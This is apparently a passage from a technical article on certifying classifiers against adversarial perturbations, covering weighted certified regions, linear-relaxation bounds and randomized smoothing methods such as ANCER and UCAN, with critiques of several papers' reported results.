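2. If the range is entirely negative, the unit outputs zero. If it is entirely positive, the unit outputs its input. If it runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, allow any output in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).
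3. Use these outputs to find the ranges for the next layer, and continue to the last one.
4. Find the smallest possible difference between the two scores. If it is positive, the account has a certificate.

The last step is a linear program. Solutions to its dual give lower bounds on the program's optimal value, and computing them takes about as much work as a backward pass through the network. The feature weights in Ω enter the dual through the term −ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖_q, where ν has one entry per feature and corresponds to the gradient. The weights also affect the ranges in the earlier steps.

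Suppose a unit has coefficients (1, 1, 1) and its input is 1 on the unaltered record. With a uniform L2 budget of 0.3, its input stays between 0.48 and 1.52, so the unit is always on. With the unit-length correlation weights from the earlier three-feature example and the same ε, the input ranges from −1.17 to 3.17. The triangle then allows an output of up to 0.86 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. A larger region therefore makes certification harder because it allows larger perturbations and makes the linear description less accurate.

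### From 34.7% to 80.2%

Erdemir and colleagues tried to certify 1,000 spam accounts at ε = 0.3. The table gives their results for the model trained with a uniform budget, so only the shape of the certified region changes.

| Region | Accounts with a certificate |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 34.7% |
| Shapley weights | 72.6% |
| Correlation weights | 76.8% |
| Covariance weights | 80.2% |

The preprint describes such results as a sign of "tighter verification". But with weights of unit length, the correlation and Shapley regions contain the uniform ball at the same ε. An account that is safe throughout the larger region is also safe in the ball, so the weighted regions should produce fewer certificates. The quick solution of the dual could reverse this order for an occasional account, but it is very unlikely to do so for 400 out of 1,000.

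The weights in this experiment must therefore have had some other scale. Erdemir and colleagues don't give one in the paper, and their released code doesn't cover this experiment. They may have skipped dividing by the length of the weight vector. Since no correlation exceeds 1, every weight 1/|ρ_i| would then be at least 1, and the region would lie inside the uniform ball. Correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give radii of 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03, compared with 0.3 for the uniform budget. The same applies to Shapley values if they divide up a predicted probability, since they can't exceed 1 either. More accounts would then get certificates simply because each certificate covers a smaller region.

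When features are standardized and the covariance is computed from all the training data, the covariance region also cannot have a larger volume than the uniform ball at the same ε. For the loan amount and repayment length, which have a correlation of 0.62, its volume is 78% of the ball's. With fifteen separate pairs of features at that correlation, it would be below 3%. The region extends further than the ball in some directions, so its certificates don't follow automatically from the uniform ones, but its smaller volume may account for much of the gain.

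A bound is normally called "tight" when it lies close to the true worst case. Running a strong attack inside the same region and comparing the lowest score it finds with the bound would measure this. Comparing bounds for different regions mostly shows how the regions differ. A fairer experiment would choose ε separately for each shape, so that every region contains the same share of real altered accounts, and then count the certificates.

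### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how large a perturbation can be without changing that answer when all features get the same amount of normally distributed noise.

The weighted version gives feature i noise with its own standard deviation σ_i. With two classes, if the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is more than a half, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

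√(Σ_i (δ_i/σ_i)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. This is a weighted L2 budget with ω_i = 1/σ_i and ε = Φ⁻¹(p). If 90% of the votes agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so a feature with noise of 0.5 has a radius of 0.64 and a feature with noise of 2 has a radius of 2.56. A frozen feature gets no noise, and the certificate then assumes that it doesn't change.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove this by changing variables. Dividing each feature by its noise level makes the noise equal in all directions, and multiplying by that level again can be treated as the classifier's first step. The original theorem holds for any classifier, including this one. The argument also covers correlated noise, which gives a tilted ellipsoid like the Mahalanobis budget, and other norms for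 which an equal-noise theorem exists.

More noise widens the region for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The best features to add noise to are therefore those the classifier does not need.

Hong and colleagues estimate p by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and they accept a 0.1% chance that their lower limit on p is wrong. Even if all the copies agree, the certified length can't exceed about 3.8 noise standard deviations.

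### The chi quantile

Erdemir and colleagues' preprint gives the same limit, Φ⁻¹(p). The final version of their theorem replaces it with the p-quantile of the chi distribution minus its median. The chi distribution describes the length of a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. For the 31 spam features and p = 0.9, the limit falls from 1.28 to 6.44 − 5.51 = 0.93.

The proof uses the wrong distribution. After rescaling the noise, it divides the space of noisy copies with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, placed so that a share p of the copies lies on one side. Which side a copy falls on depends only on the component of its noise along the perturbation, which is a single normally distributed number. With a cutoff of 6.44 standard deviations, practically all the copies would be on one side instead of 90%.

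The resulting certificates are still valid. The quantile at p of the length of normal noise is known to exceed the median by at most Φ⁻¹(p), so the chi limit is never too large. In this example, though, it reduces the radius by 28%. When the votes are equal, the formula shortens certificates for uniform and weighted noise by the same factor, so it doesn't favor either.

### Searching for the largest region

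*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, searches for the certified box with the largest volume around each input, whereas the regions discussed so far had shapes chosen in advance. The search uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the requirement that the certificate hold into a penalty and adjusts that penalty during the search. The resulting boxes had larger volumes than uniform ones, and they were larger for robust models than for ordinary models.

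For a linear model, one can find the largest box by hand. Suppose the coefficients are 6, 3 and 1, and the record's margin is 10. A box with radii r_1, r_2 and r_3 is certified if 6r_1 + 3r_2 + r_3 is at most 10. Each box in the table uses the whole margin.

| Radii | r_1, r_2, r_3 | Volume relative to uniform | Smallest radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse to the coefficients | 0.56, 1.11, 3.33 | 2.06 | 0.56 |
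| Proportional to the coefficients | 1.30, 0.65, 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The box with the largest volume gives the most influential feature the least room, which is the opposite of what correlation weighting does. This doesn't mean that training should do the same, because the search finds features to which a finished model is insensitive, and an attacker may have no interest in changing those. Erdemir and colleagues point out that Liu, Tomioka and Cevher certify models that are already trained, without accounting for correlations between features.

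The table also gives another reason to doubt the certificates for the spam detector. If the detector relies on the features with high correlations or Shapley values, certification should be harder with radii proportional to those scores than with a uniform box of the same volume.

For a fixed model, changing the shape of the certified box cannot increase its smallest radius. If every radius exceeded 1 in the example, a uniform box with a radius above 1 would fit inside the certified box, so the certificate would cover it too. The volume can still grow, because slightly reducing the radius of a sensitive feature frees enough margin to greatly increase the radii of other features.

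Smoothing is different because changing the noise changes the classifier. If a classifier uses only the first of two features, adding noise to the second has no effect on the vote, so the second feature's radius can grow without limit while the first's stays the same.

*ANCER* (2021), a method by Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, uses this freedom. For each input, it looks for the noise levels θ_i that maximize

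r · (θ_1θ_2…θ_d)^(1/d), with every θ_ir at least as large as the best radius for equal noise

where r is the certified length measured in units of the noise. The quantity being maximized is the geometric mean of the feature radii, a measure of volume that doesn't explode as features are added. The condition is meant to keep the smallest radius from falling. ANCER starts from equal noise, improves a relaxed version of this objective by gradient steps, and passes the result to Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure.

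### Noise fitted to each image

Hong and colleagues call their method UCAN and compare three ways of setting the noise. The simplest is a fixed pattern with less noise at the center of the image than at the edges. The second learns one set of noise levels for a whole dataset. The third uses a small network to generate noise levels for each image, along with an offset that shifts the average of the noisy copies away from the original image.

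The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the per-image version. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the method classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated size. UCAN has two rows, one for the smallest feature radius and one for the geometric mean.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 14 | 7 |
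| ANCER | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 |
| UCAN, geometric mean | 84 | 82 | 74 | 68 | 61 |
| UCAN, smallest radius | 83 | 81 | 77 | 73 | 68 |

On ImageNet, UCAN's geometric-mean results equal ANCER's at 0.5 (66%) and 1.0 (62%) and are higher at 3.0 (47% against 32%). The paper doesn't state which measure the ANCER figures use.

The two UCAN rows can't describe the same model. A geometric mean is never lower than the smallest number in it, so the figures in the geometric-mean row should be at least as high as those in the smallest-radius row, but from 1.0 onward they are lower. Hong and colleagues train with a different version of the loss for each measure, which probably explains this. If so, the model trained for the smallest radius also does better on the geometric mean at those radii.

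A more serious problem is that the per-image certificates don't apply when the classifier computes its noise from an altered image. The theorem requires the same noise for the original image and the altered one. Hong and colleagues meet this requirement by computing the noise and the offset from the clean image and keeping them fixed for every perturbation. But a deployed classifier receives only the altered image, and if it runs the generator on that, it gets different noise and a different offset. ANCER has the same problem and handles it by storing the noise levels of inputs it has already certified. Hong and colleagues consider it an advantage that UCAN doesn't need this memory.

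In an extreme case, the generator could correctly classify every clean image and use the offset to move it onto a perfect example of its class. The noisy copies would all be easy to classify, and the certificate would be very large. But a tiny change to the original image might make the generator misclassify it and produce the wrong offset.

Some results suggest that UCAN benefits from a milder form of this. For L1 perturbations with normally distributed noise, it certifies 47% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3.5 and none at 4.0, which fits the ceiling of about 3.8. Under the stated settings, no pixel's noise has a standard deviation above 1, so for almost half the images, the predicted class gets more than 99.9% of the votes even with a standard deviation of at least 0.9 in every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.9 is nearly the whole range from black to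 white. Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for the heavy noise. An attack on the complete system, with the generator run on each altered image, would show how much of the robustness is real.

The noise learned for a whole dataset avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on the input. It gave a modest improvement when measured by smallest radius and a large one when measured by volume. Hong and colleagues explain that the generator can put little noise on the important pixels, which keeps the images recognizable, and more on the others to keep the same average. But the smallest radius depends on the pixels with the least noise, so reducing the noise there also shrinks that radius, which roughly cancels the benefit. The fixed pattern improved the smallest radius only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 it made the results worse.

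### Which measure fits the attacker

The smallest radius is the right measure if the attacker may change any feature and the defender doesn't know which. Volume gives little information about this case. In 31 dimensions, the region becomes 19 times as large if every radius grows by 10%, but also if a single radius grows 19-fold, even if no attacker can change that feature. Volume is more useful for studying a model, for example to find features that don't affect its predictions.

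A defender who knows the attacker's radii can check whether a certificate covers every attack. Suppose the attacker can move feature i by up to a_i, and the certified box has radius r_i for that feature. The box covers the attacker's whole set when the smallest ratio r_i/a_i, taken over the features the attacker can change, is at least 1. If a_i = 1 for every feature, this ratio is the ordinary smallest radius.

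In the linear example, the largest-volume box contains every perturbation available to an attacker with radii of 0.5, 1 and 3, but the uniform box does not. The smallest ratio of certified radius to attacker radius is 1.11 for the largest-volume box and 0.33 for the uniform one. For an attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.8, the smallest ratios are 0.69 and 1.25, so only the uniform box is large enough.
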